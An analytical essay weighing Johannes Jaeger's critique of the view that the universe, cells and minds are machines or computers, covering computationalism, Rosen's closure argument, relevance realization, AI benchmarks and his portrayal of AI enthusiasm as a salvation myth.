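# Johannes Jaeger's critique of the machine view of the world and his book "Beyond the Age of Machines"

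## The book and its target: the universe as clock and as computer

Johannes Jaeger (born 1973) is a biologist and philosopher who argues that modern scientists have mistaken the world for a machine. In his view, they first pictured it as a clock and now picture it as a computer. He sees this mistake in physics, in the study of living cells, and in current hopes and fears about artificial intelligence. He is writing a book on the subject, *Beyond the Age of Machines*, and publishing the text online as he writes.

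Jaeger spent the first part of his career in the kind of science he now criticises. He comes from Chur in Switzerland and studied biology there and abroad, ending at Stony Brook in New York, according to the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's profile *Johannes Jäger, Ph.D*. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *Johannes Jäger*, he trained as a geneticist of the fruit fly *Drosophila* and as a modeller of gene networks. From 2008 to 2015 he ran a laboratory at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, a period covered in the FEBS Network's *Johannes Jaeger*. His talk *Life’s Attractors*, given in those years at the KLI, an institute near Vienna for the study of evolution and cognition, dealt with the gap genes, a small set of genes that divide the early fly embryo into broad regions from head to tail. Each gap gene's protein turns other gap genes up or down. The modeller writes an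 equation for how fast each protein builds up and decays, fits the equations to measurements from real embryos, and checks whether the computer reproduces the pattern. Jaeger later became director of the KLI and now works as a freelance researcher and teacher.

The podcast Brain Inspired lists *Beyond the Age of Machines* as a work in progress that can be read on Jaeger's website, Expanding Possibilities. The biography for his workshop at the hackers' congress 39C3, *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology* (2025), describes the book's subject as "a metamodern science for the 21st century". Metamodernism is a movement to rebuild shared knowledge after postmodern criticism without claiming certainty. So Jaeger's aim is a different kind of science, and his critique of the machine view is preparation for it. The book may still change, but he has made the critique in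 several finished papers, talks and essays since 2023.

### Mechanisms, machines and Turing machines

The machine view of the world is the belief that the universe, organisms and minds work like machines, and that someone who knew enough could predict and control them. Some people hold versions of this view. Quanta Magazine (2026), reporting on a dispute among biologists, described one in which organisms are automata directed by their genes. Jaeger's case against the machine view depends on distinguishing some terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

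Jaeger uses "mechanism" to mean a set of parts that act on one another by fixed rules and so lead from a starting point to a definite outcome. Examples include the gears of a clock and the enzymes that break down sugar in a cell. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) reserves "machine" for mechanisms on which an outside agent has imposed a purpose. Anyone who knows that purpose can describe how the machine works as an algorithm, a sequence of exactly defined steps. For example, a lawn mower carries out the procedure of mowing a lawn.

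A Turing machine is an abstract device that the English mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each blank or holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A finite table specifies, for each symbol and internal state, what the head writes, which way it moves and when it stops. For example, two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, write a stroke and halt. If the head starts on the first of three strokes, it moves past them, writes a fourth and stops. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can do the work of any other Turing machine by reading that machine's table from its own tape. Ordinary computers follow this design, except that their memory is finite.

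Jaeger has changed his definition of a machine since 2023. *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026, defines a machine as "any physical system whose functions can be simulated perfectly by a UTM" (a universal Turing machine). The definition no longer includes an outside purpose, though he still argues that every computer needs one. Under the 2023 wording, the universe cannot be a machine unless somebody built it for something, so the definition alone settles the question for anyone who doubts that there was a builder. Under the 2026 wording, the answer depends on whether a computer could in principle reproduce everything that physics describes, which gives his opponents something to dispute.

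### From cathedral clocks to calculating space

In *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, a 2026 podcast interview with Matthew Sheffield, Jaeger said the belief that people and the world are machines is about 400 years old. He dates it to two essays that he says René Descartes published in about 1642, one declaring living beings automata and the other declaring the world a machine. Clocks, which were on show in the cathedrals, were the most advanced technology of the day, so people came to see the universe as clockwork.

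The dates are a little off, though the figure of four centuries still holds. Descartes had written *The World* and its companion piece on the human body by 1633, but held them back when the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo. They appeared only in the 1660s, more than ten years after his death. His contemporaries could instead read the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), which describes the body as "a machine made by the hands of God", a passage quoted in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (2021), and later the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644). The comparison of the heavens to a clock is older still. Johannes Kepler wrote in a 1605 letter that he wanted to show that the celestial machine is a kind of clockwork.

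Jaeger also leaves out that Descartes made an exception for the human mind, which bears on his argument more than the dates do. Descartes wrote in the *Discourse* that reason is a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does. Jaeger's own claim that living beings can judge what a situation calls for, and that machines cannot, is distantly related to this argument. Julien Offray de La Mettrie dropped the exception in *Man a Machine* (1747). The machine view quickly met resistance and has had organised opponents for most of its history. In the 1750s, naturalists found that an embryo forms step by step rather than simply enlarging from a tiny finished copy. *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* traces the sharp line between organisms and machines to the debates that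 followed.

Jaeger next cites the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could therefore calculate the entire past and future. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace introduced it at the start of a book about probability to argue that human beings will always remain infinitely far from such knowledge and so have to work with likelihoods.

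Turing's work changed the picture of the universe from a clock to a computer, though he did not intend this. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by following rules. Turing asked what such a person does (looks at a symbol, keeps something in mind, writes, moves on) and turned the answer into the tape and instruction table of his theoretical machine. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) insist that his theory was a model of this one human activity, not of the brain or of physical reality.

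Computationalism extends this view to the mind by treating thinking as a form of computation. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, credit the philosopher Hilary Putnam with its classic form in the 1960s. Putnam noticed that the same program can run on different hardware, and that the same mental state, such as pain, can occur in creatures with very different bodies. He thought the best explanation of both facts was that a mental state is a state of a program. Jaeger told Sheffield that until about the Second World War even the most rational thinkers put judgment first and calculation second. Thomas Hobbes is an exception, since he wrote in 1655 that by reasoning he meant computation, which he explained as adding and subtracting.

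The last view is pancomputationalism, the stronger claim that every physical process is a computation. Jaeger says it is 30 years old, "40 maybe by now", but it is about two decades older than that. Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who had built one of the first programmable computers in 1941, proposed in a 1967 article and then in his 1969 book *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space") that the universe may be a vast grid of cells, each updating itself from its neighbours by a fixed rule. Jaeger's own 2023 paper cites work by Robin Gandy from 1980 and by David Deutsch from 1984. The earlier date fits Jaeger's view that people model the world on the best technology they have, since Zuse had built computers before he suggested that the universe might be one.

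### The map and the territory

Jaeger's philosophical argument starts from a claim he made to Sheffield, that everything we know began as somebody's experience. We put experience into words to share it and turn the words into numbers to test it, and each step leaves something out. People then mistake the theory for the world it describes. Alfred North Whitehead called this the fallacy of misplaced concreteness in 1925, and Bishop and Nasuto trace the better-known version, that the map is not the territory, to Alfred Korzybski in 1933. The mistake is easy to make with computers because simulations are so good. Jaeger gives the example of a waterfall, which a computer can simulate without getting anyone wet.

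As it stands, this argument shows only that being able to simulate a process doesn't prove the process is a computation. It may still be one, since a computational description of a process is sometimes correct. The waterfall example doesn't settle the question either, because although simulated water is not wet, a simulated addition is an addition, and a proof found by a computer is a proof. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like water or more like adding.

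Jaeger also argues that an algorithm works on symbols, and that a symbol has to stand for something, which requires a living agent who means or reads something by it. A planet's orbit around the sun involves no symbols until an astronomer describes it with equations. Most physical processes therefore don't perform computations; only our simulations of them do. To think otherwise is to commit what the philosopher Jack Copeland calls the equivalence fallacy, which is treating Turing's account of rule-following calculation as an account of physics.

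This is a good argument against Zuse's universe. It works much less well against Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who thinks that brains compute and that most other things do not. In *Physical Computation* (2015), Piccinini counts a system as computing only if it is a mechanism with the function of turning inputs into outputs by a rule that could apply equally well in another material. A stomach does not compute because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food, and a planetary system does not compute because it has no function. Piccinini also denies that computation needs meaning. If he is right, Jaeger's point about symbols does not apply to his account.

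Bishop and Nasuto object to this "mechanistic" computationalism on the grounds that someone still has to decide what counts as a state of the system, where the system ends and how its physical states correspond to the steps of a computation. They argue that the physical facts alone do not settle these questions. They may be right, but a physiologist makes similar decisions about where a heart ends and why its function is to pump rather than to make a thumping sound. Few people conclude that hearts pump only relative to an observer, and Jaeger has less reason to than most, because he believes that organisms have purposes of their own. Bishop and Nasuto would need to show that computing depends more on an observer's decisions than pumping does.

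The gap between Jaeger and defenders of computationalism depends on which of Jaeger's texts one reads. The 2026 essay calls computationalism a "dogmatic belief system". In 2023, Jaeger wrote that it is "not wrong per se" and that computation does occur in cognitive systems, as a small part of what they do. In *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment*, a defender of computational explanation claims only that explanations in cognitive science require computational mechanisms, and leaves aside the stronger thesis that computation is enough for a mind. Jaeger's 2023 position is probably compatible with that narrower claim.

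### What the demon cannot do

Jaeger objects that Laplace's demon would have to be outside the universe to survey all of it and calculate its future, which would effectively make the demon a god. He says the same of whoever is supposed to be running the universe as a simulation. The people who now hope to engineer the future are inside the universe and very small compared with it.

Jaeger is right that being inside the world makes a difference, because a predictor that belongs to it has to include itself and its own prediction in the calculation. If it announces the result, somebody can set out to prove it wrong. This is an argument against complete prediction, but the world might still run like clockwork even if nobody in it could predict everything. Laplace thought roughly that. Turing's own theory supports a similar conclusion. He proved in 1936 that no general procedure can predict what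 every program will do, so even if the universe were a computer, its inhabitants could not always predict what would happen. The demon argument weakens the machine view's belief that we could use the world's rules to foresee and steer it, but not its belief that the world follows rules.

Jaeger also argues from experience. He told Sheffield that every time we interfere in a complex system, there are unintended consequences, and he ranks this among the most robust findings of the last 400 years. This is a sound warning to engineers, but it doesn't work as evidence that the world is not a machine. Programmers who change one line in a large piece of software also get unintended consequences, and software runs on a machine by any definition Jaeger has offered.

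### "Not a single shred"

Jaeger says in the same interview that there is "not a single shred" of evidence that the universe is calculable, controllable and predictable, and that the idea is a metaphysical assumption. Taken literally, this cannot be right. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position on the first night they looked. That is evidence that at least one large part of the universe is calculable. The models of fly embryos from Jaeger's old field are more modest evidence. Jaeger himself calls computational models powerful scientific tools and accepts that organisms contain mechanisms. Prediction also has limits. Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that small errors in our knowledge of the inner planets' positions grow about tenfold every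 ten million years, so their distant future cannot be predicted even though they obey Newton's laws very closely.

So the claim has to be about the leap from "much of the world is a mechanism" to "all of it is a computation", and there Jaeger's case is stronger. A Turing machine can print any finite list of measurements, if only because the list can be written into its table of instructions. No experiment could therefore refute the bare statement that everything is computable. This supports Jaeger's view that computationalism about the mind is untestable even in principle, but it also means that no experiment could confirm that not everything is computable.

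More specific versions of the claim that the universe is a computer could be shown to be false. Jaeger and colleagues object that physical processes, unlike the steps of an algorithm, do not look discrete and are rarely deterministic. Deutsch had already argued in the 1980s that Turing's machine, which is discrete, cannot perfectly simulate even classical physics, which is continuous, and he proposed a universal quantum computer in its place. Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage calculated in 2012 that a universe on the simplest kind of grid could leave a directional pattern that physicists can look for in the most energetic cosmic rays.

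Many scientists who use machine models would say they don't hold the view Jaeger criticises. The biologist Michael Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, advises patients to choose an orthopaedic surgeon who thinks of the body as a mechanical machine, but not a psychotherapist who does. He treats the machine as one way of viewing a system, useful for some purposes, and holds that no formal model captures everything a system can do. Jaeger's charge of bad metaphysics doesn't apply to someone who uses machine models this way. It does apply to those who say that the world simply is a machine, but it shows only that they have assumed this, not that they are wrong. To show that they are wrong, Jaeger needs at least one thing in nature that is demonstrably not a machine, and his candidate is the living cell.

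## The living cell: why Jaeger says organisms are not machines

A bacterium builds itself, making its own parts from the nutrients it takes in, and Jaeger thinks this sets it apart from every machine. He relies on a model by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who divides a cell's work into three processes.

Metabolism turns nutrients into building blocks and joins them into large molecules, including proteins and the fatty molecules of the cell membrane. A new protein is a loose chain that works only once it folds into the right shape. Most proteins fold by themselves, but only if the acidity, the salts and the other molecules around them stay within narrow limits. The membrane maintains those conditions with transporters that let some substances through and pump others in or out. The transporters are folded proteins too, so the cell needs metabolism and a suitable interior to make them.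 If a poison blocks them, the interior changes, new proteins fold badly, the enzymes that run metabolism fail, and the cell can no longer replace its transporters.

### How a cell comes to have goals

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the name autopoiesis to this ability of a living system to produce and maintain its own parts and organization. Jaeger and colleagues describe it more exactly using the idea of a constraint, something that channels a process without being changed by it. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and is still there afterwards. In a cell, each constraint depends on at least one other for its existence and helps to produce at least one other, which is called closure of constraints. Matter and energy still have to flow through the cell, because its constraints decay and rebuilding them takes physical work. A candle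 flame also keeps itself going by burning fuel, but it lacks this closure because it doesn't make its own wick.

Jaeger bases natural agency on closure. A cell that stops rebuilding itself dies, so things can go well or badly for it, and its most basic goal is to keep existing. It also has to act on its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar and away from poison. Jaeger calls the bacterium an agent because the standard by which its actions succeed or fail comes from its own organization. He doesn't think the bacterium intends or feels anything.

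### Three contrasts with algorithms

In his 2023 paper *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger draws three contrasts between organisms and algorithms. One is that organisms have their own goals, whereas algorithms get theirs from people. For example, engineers decide that a language model should learn to complete text. Jaeger made the same point to Sheffield about newer software agents, whose personalities people write in a "soul file".

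Human drives also come from outside, from evolution and upbringing, yet we still regard hunger as a person's own. Jaeger can reply that evolution is not an agent with purposes, and that a hungry person will die without food. The contrast then depends less on where a goal came from than on whether anything is at stake. He says that an algorithm does no work to persist, and that people can store, erase and reload it indefinitely. But laboratories also freeze larvae of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, nervous system included, and thaw them alive years later. So at least some organisms have to work to stay alive only while they are active.

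Jaeger also says that hardware and software are separate in a computer but fused in a cell. Computer designers keep the two apart so that one machine can run any program. A cell's genes, which people often compare to software, specify the amino acid chains that fold into proteins, and some of those proteins read and regulate the genes. If DNA were the tape of a Turing machine, the tape would have to produce the head that reads it. The genes don't specify the whole process, since folding also depends on conditions inside the cell. Jaeger is right about this difference, but it is less clear why a system would have to build its own hardware to be intelligent.

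His remaining contrast uses a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, every problem is already well defined. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and nobody can list all the problems in advance. Jaeger places organisms in a large world and every algorithm in a small one, which consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. He thinks a robot's sensors don't change this, because people decide how the sensors turn the world into data.

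This argument seems to confuse the rules by which a computer executes a program with the problems the program deals with. The rules are well defined, but it doesn't follow that every problem is. The chemical reactions in a neuron also follow definite rules, and people still face vague problems. An organism's access to the world can be narrow too. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, steers using only five kinds of receptor.

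### Working out what matters

In a large world, an organism has to pick out what matters before it has a problem to solve. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it. What matters depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. A porpoise and a single-celled paramecium both swim in water, but the paramecium is so small that the water is like syrup, and it has to drill its way through.

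Jaeger and colleagues start from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 account of problem solving. A formal problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and solving it means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The number of possible sequences is usually astronomical, so real agents use rules of thumb that ignore most of them. But an agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a suitable rule. If it does this by another search, that search needs its own goal and limits, which require a further search, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues add that the features that might matter form no definite list and share no property by which a program could recognise them. Since organisms do pick out what matters, they conclude that organisms must do it by some means other than an algorithm.

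The regress stops once an agent responds to some things by default, instead of reasoning its way to every decision about what matters. Bacteria do this. Those that swam towards sugar left more descendants, so today's bacteria have a built-in mechanism that responds to sugar and ignores most other things. Jaeger and colleagues call this an evolved automatism and count it as basic relevance realization. Training could stop the regress in a program in much the same way.

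Jaeger admitted to Sheffield that a bacterium does this "very mechanistically", but said that its kind must occasionally have done something nobody could have formalised beforehand, or we would not have evolved from something like it. On this account, the ability that algorithms lack belongs more to a lineage over many generations than to any one bacterium. Jaeger and colleagues explain this ability as the result of a loop between goals, actions and opportunities. Each action changes what the surroundings offer, which can give the organism new goals and new ways to act, so nobody can list all the possibilities in advance.

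### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger uses his picture of the cell to argue against a thought experiment that the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1988 and the philosopher David Chalmers developed in 1995. In it, surgeons replace one of your neurons with a device that does the same job, then another, until your brain consists entirely of devices. You don't seem to disappear at any step, so your mind apparently depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of.

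Jaeger compares this with the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one until none were original. A plank has a fixed shape and job, so a new plank can take over completely. But a neuron grows, responds to hormones and neighbouring cells, and behaves differently depending on its history. Nobody can list everything it does, so nobody can know that a device does all of it. A ship can also be repaired in dry dock, whereas surgeons would have to make each swap while the brain was running because, Jaeger says, any interruption would be lethal.

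The missing dry dock is the weaker objection, because cells replace their own proteins while running and the frozen roundworms survive an interruption. Jaeger's point about neurons is a serious problem for people who expect to copy a mind by recording its nerve impulses. It is less of a problem for Chalmers, who argues only that experience would survive if the devices reproduced the workings of neurons in enough detail. If it didn't, a person's experience could fade away while that person went on sincerely describing vivid colours, which Chalmers finds implausible. Jaeger gives good reasons to doubt that anyone could build such devices. To show that they are impossible in principle, he needs a further argument, which he takes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen.

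### Can a computer simulate closure?

Rosen argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that no computer model can capture everything a living system might do. He described the cell's circular organization with functions. Metabolism f turns food a into products b, so f(a) = b. A repair function Φ uses the products to make new metabolic machinery, so Φ(b) = f. A third function β makes new repair machinery, so β(f) = Φ. Rosen showed that under certain conditions the products b can serve as β, and then none of the machinery has to come from outside. Jaeger compares this kind of circular definition to "the biggest fish in the pond", which picks out a fish by reference to a group it belongs to. He argues that the circularity makes it impossible to define all the states a cell could be in.

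Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied to Rosen in *A Computable Expression of Closure to Efficient Causation* (2009). They wrote the loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language from the 1930s that can express exactly what Turing machines can compute. A function in this language can take any function as input, including itself, so circular definitions are allowed. They concluded that a computer could in principle simulate closure, but left open whether closure captures everything important about life.

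Jaeger cites their paper and concedes that algorithms can reproduce self-production "at some level", but he has two answers. In *The Cyborg Myth* he says that even programs that rewrite their own instructions need fixed rules for the rewriting, which somebody has to supply. He also says that a simulation can reproduce much of what a cell does but never everything it could come to do. He presents this limit as proved by Rosen, although he also calls it Rosen's conjecture. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that the proof contains an error.

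Neither answer is convincing as it stands. A cell's chemistry also follows rules that the cell did not make, and Jaeger insists that life breaks no law of physics. No real computer could use those laws to simulate every molecule in a cell and its surroundings, with random numbers wherever physics leaves the outcome to chance. But to claim that such a simulation would miss something in principle, Jaeger needs to identify a physical process that no computer can approximate, or a behaviour that does not follow from physics, and he has not done so. He says that living organization depends on history as well as on laws, but a simulation also has a history.

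His argument is stronger against the simulations biologists can actually run. In 2022 Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues simulated the growth of a bacterium with only 493 genes. They had to list its reactions beforehand, so the simulated cell could not evolve a new one.

Jaeger also considers a computer that controls the factory that makes its hardware. He objects that the factory needs machines, which need other machines to make them, and so on until people step in. Yet a new cell also needs a working cell to produce it, and Jaeger says that all of a cell's processes have to be running before any of them can start. Each cell solves this problem by inheriting working machinery from its parent. A factory that could make all of its own parts could likewise supply working machinery to the next factory.

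Even a perfect simulation of a cell would not be alive in Jaeger's sense, because it would make no proteins and its membrane would hold nothing in. This is the waterfall argument again, which Bishop and Nasuto trace to the philosopher John Searle's 1980 remark about simulated rainstorms. Functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, can reply that a simulated addition is still an addition. They can extend this reply to picking out what matters, because a program that reliably finds the important sentence in a long document has really found it. Jaeger would answer that the sentence matters to the reader and not to the program, which may be true but is no reason to expect the program to miss it.

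### The dispute with Bongard and Levin

Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, argue that people who draw a sharp line between organisms and machines are thinking of outdated machines. In 2020 their team used a computer to search for body shapes that could move, then built some of them out of frog skin and heart cells. Like a machine, each of these "xenobots" has a shape that people chose for their own purposes, but its cells maintain themselves.

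Jaeger can reply that the cells were alive before anyone rearranged them. He also predicted in 2023 that artificial general intelligence, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory, so xenobots don't contradict what he says about digital computers. But they show that one thing can have both a purpose imposed from outside and goals of its own.

Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) describes Jaeger's essay "Why TAME is lame" as a "caustic critique" of Levin's work. Jaeger and colleagues class Bongard and Levin as pancomputationalists. The label fits Levin's later writing poorly, since he says that formal models don't capture everything that computers or organisms can do. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025), Levin and Watson also grant that many abilities of cells seem unlike the behaviour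 of machines.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) take a position between the two camps in *A Matter of Time*. They build on Hofmeyr's model of the cell, but they don't treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. They ask separately whether a system regenerates its own constraints, acts to stay viable, anticipates future events, and can change what it will be able to do later. Experiments could then show which of these a given cell or robot does. They regard purpose from within as one sign among several, which cannot by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. Their position keeps most of Jaeger's biology but not his sharp boundary between organisms and machines.

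### Which of his claims can be tested

In 2023, Jaeger also assessed AI against seven marks of general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous situations, and creating new representations of what one knows. He accepted that algorithms could reason, solve problems and do the kind of learning that people can put into explicit statements. He wrote that they could not deal with the other four, and saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon.

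In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". A reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to answer. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that several programs built on language models had passed 90% by 2019. This counts against Jaeger's statement that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity, because the programs usually resolved it. Jaeger can reply that the problem is already well defined, since each sentence comes with a question and two possible answers. The results don't show that the programs could work out for themselves what the problem is in a vague situation.

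Algorithms' success in mathematics does not by itself contradict Jaeger, because he named long mathematical proofs among the things they do better than people. A proof that rests on a new idea is harder for him to explain, since he also wrote that these systems do not "conceive" or "create". He could say that the theorem was a well-defined problem and that the idea was already in one of the possible proofs, but this is also true of every idea that a human mathematician has found.

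Tests like these don't show whether AI can set its own goals, since people choose the tasks. It is hard to imagine a result that would show this, because Jaeger defines natural agency as requiring goals that arise from a need to stay alive. An AI that chose its own research topics for years would still not qualify unless it also made and maintained itself. This is a claim about what "agent" should mean, and no benchmark can test it. Nor can a benchmark test his statement to Sheffield that language models will "never" think under the present paradigm, if he means that only living things can think.

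Jaeger moves between this conceptual claim and the prediction that algorithms will fail at certain tasks. In the 2023 paper he accepts that they may outdo people at particular cognitive tasks by imitation, and he and his colleagues accept that algorithms may superficially mimic relevance realization. If every success counts as mimicry, no result can prove him wrong, but then his theory gives no reason to expect AI to fail at any particular task.

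## AI enthusiasm as a story of salvation

Jaeger thinks people expect so much of AI because they already believe that minds are machines. If a mind is software, engineers could write a better one, a superintelligence far more capable than any human. They could also "upload" your mind by copying it from your brain to a computer, and you could live for as long as the computer kept running. And if the whole world is calculable, a superintelligence could work out how to steer it. Jaeger uses the term "tech-transcendentalism" for the belief that technology will free humanity from its bodily and earthly limits.

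In a 2023 essay, *Machine Metaphysics and the Cult of Techno-Transcendentalism*, he compared this belief to the medieval Catholic story of salvation. He summarised the essay in December 2025 in a one-hour workshop at 39C3, that year's Chaos Communication Congress. He and his co-host ElleJay, who works in IT security, gave most of the hour to a discussion of how to oppose the ideology.

### How much depends on the machine view

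Uploading depends heavily on the idea that a mind is software. The copy would have to think and feel, and it would have to be you, not just a program that talks like you. If Jaeger is right about living brains, no digital copy could meet these conditions.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. A machine could be superintelligent in this sense without being alive, feeling anything or having goals of its own.

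Jaeger claimed in his 2023 paper that pancomputationalism, the view that the universe is a computer, is behind enthusiastic claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). One of his examples is a paper in which Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4. But by his own account, they based their argument on the model's ability to solve new and difficult problems in several fields. One can accept that evidence without having any opinion on pancomputationalism.

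Jaeger called artificial superintelligence "an unrealistic myth" in the same paper. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced people inside the industry that superintelligence was imminent. They may be wrong, but they base their view on results rather than metaphysics.

### Gods, devils and the end of the world

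In the story of salvation that Jaeger and ElleJay describe in their text for 39C3, the world is about to fall apart, and machines will soon outclass us and take on the role of gods. Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, expect properly aligned machines to let us upload our minds, live forever and conquer the galaxy. For the story's devil, Jaeger and ElleJay cite the investor Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist, whom they describe as a force that stops technology from saving humanity.

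Other writers have made the same comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared the predictions of Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian prophecies. In both, a perfect world soon replaces this flawed one, and those who enter it have new and better bodies. Meghan O'Gieblyn, whom Jaeger and ElleJay cite, discusses the parallel between transhumanism and Christian resurrection in The Nation's *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism with Meghan O’Gieblyn* (2024). Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, and many are firm atheists. The engineer Anthony Levandowski, however, founded a church for the worship of AI. He closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

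Jaeger and ElleJay wrongly describe "doomers" as people who see humanity as a stage between apes and machines and therefore welcome its extinction. The word usually refers to people who think AI may well kill everyone, and most of them want to prevent it. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that several leading AI executives had backed a coordinated slowdown to protect humanity from worst-case scenarios.

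Some people hold the view that Jaeger and ElleJay describe. Moravec looked forward to intelligent machines as humanity's children and heirs, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2023 that we should prepare for AI to succeed us instead of resisting it. But both are optimists about AI. Most doomers fit the religious parallel poorly, because they warn of disaster in order to prevent it, while in the Book of Revelation the end is certain and the faithful look forward to it.

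### Who gains from the story

Jaeger and ElleJay also argue that the story hides a political programme they call neofeudalism, in which a few billionaires would get the benefits of technology while everyone else paid for them. The two hosts say these billionaires also hope to survive a coming crisis without having to worry about everyone else. They think other people accept the story partly because those people know little about the movement and partly because they badly want a hopeful vision of the future.

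This charge combines a claim about effects with a claim about intentions. AI could concentrate wealth even if everyone who promotes it means well, and economists can measure whether it does. Intentions are harder to establish, and Jaeger is inconsistent about them. The workshop text describes an agenda "designed to enrich" a small elite, but in his interview with Sheffield he said he was not accusing these people of bad intentions. He said many of them were truly deluded, although he suspected some of planning around a collapse they expected.

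The charge also covers too many people. Jaeger and ElleJay apply it to seven schools of thought that critics group under the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism and effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with the money they have. They have paid for large numbers of malaria nets in poor countries, and it is hard to see how that serves billionaires.

Jaeger told Sheffield that rich sponsors favour researchers who say that everything is computation and that we can therefore engineer everything, including our own immortality. In his account, the researchers tell the sponsors a story they like, the sponsors pay for more of it, and eventually enough people believe it. Such funding could well make an idea more prominent than the evidence for it deserves, but Jaeger gives only examples. To show that this has happened, he would have to compare the researchers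 whom sponsors support with the rest of the field. The idea also did not originate with today's sponsors, since Hilary Putnam was comparing minds to programs in the 1960s.

### What remains of the critique

A belief that resembles a religion and has rich sponsors can still be true. Johannes Kepler thought the planets' orbits expressed God's plan, and he worked for the Holy Roman Emperor, yet astronomers still use his laws of planetary motion. Jaeger's own forecast also partly resembles the kind of story he criticises, which doesn't make it wrong either. He told Sheffield that enough people will probably see the need to change course only after a major breakdown, and he hopes that they will then build a better society.

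The comparison with religion is still a good reason to check the evidence more carefully. In 1927, Sigmund Freud defined an illusion as a belief that people hold largely because they wish it were true. He added that an illusion need not be false. A girl may imagine that a prince will marry her, for example, and this occasionally happens. A useful check is whether the evidence would convince someone who didn't share the wish. Evidence of what AI can do passes this check, because it convinces people who dread superintelligence as well as people who long for it. Jaeger's critique is strongest on mind uploading, which fails the check because nobody has copied a human mind and no agreed test would show whether a copy was conscious or was the same person.

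A promise of salvation can also distort people's judgement, since almost any harm along the way looks small if the reward is eternal life and a galaxy to live in. The same reasoning can favour delay as well as haste. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that so many people could live in the far future that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Either way, the needs of people alive today can start to look minor. Jaeger complains that we value breakneck innovation over progress in living together and meeting basic needs, and this complaint doesn't depend on the comparison with religion.

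### The dangers Jaeger sees instead

Jaeger's main worry is that people will hand judgment and responsibility to tools that have neither. He described this to Sheffield as a "reverse centaur". Chess players use "centaur", the creature with a human head on a horse's body, to mean a person who plays with a computer's help. In a reverse centaur, the machine directs and the person does the legwork, as when an app sets a delivery driver's route and pace. This can happen without any drive for power in the app, because people give their power away.

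Jaeger is also concerned about imitation people, and in the 2023 paper he quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought "counterfeit people" at least as serious a threat to society as counterfeit money. Jaeger wants designers to make algorithms clearly distinguishable from real agents. But Dennett did not share Jaeger's view of life. Dennett compared the mind to software and saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have one. You can support a ban on imitation people whichever of them is right, because a chatbot that passes itself off as a person deceives people either way.

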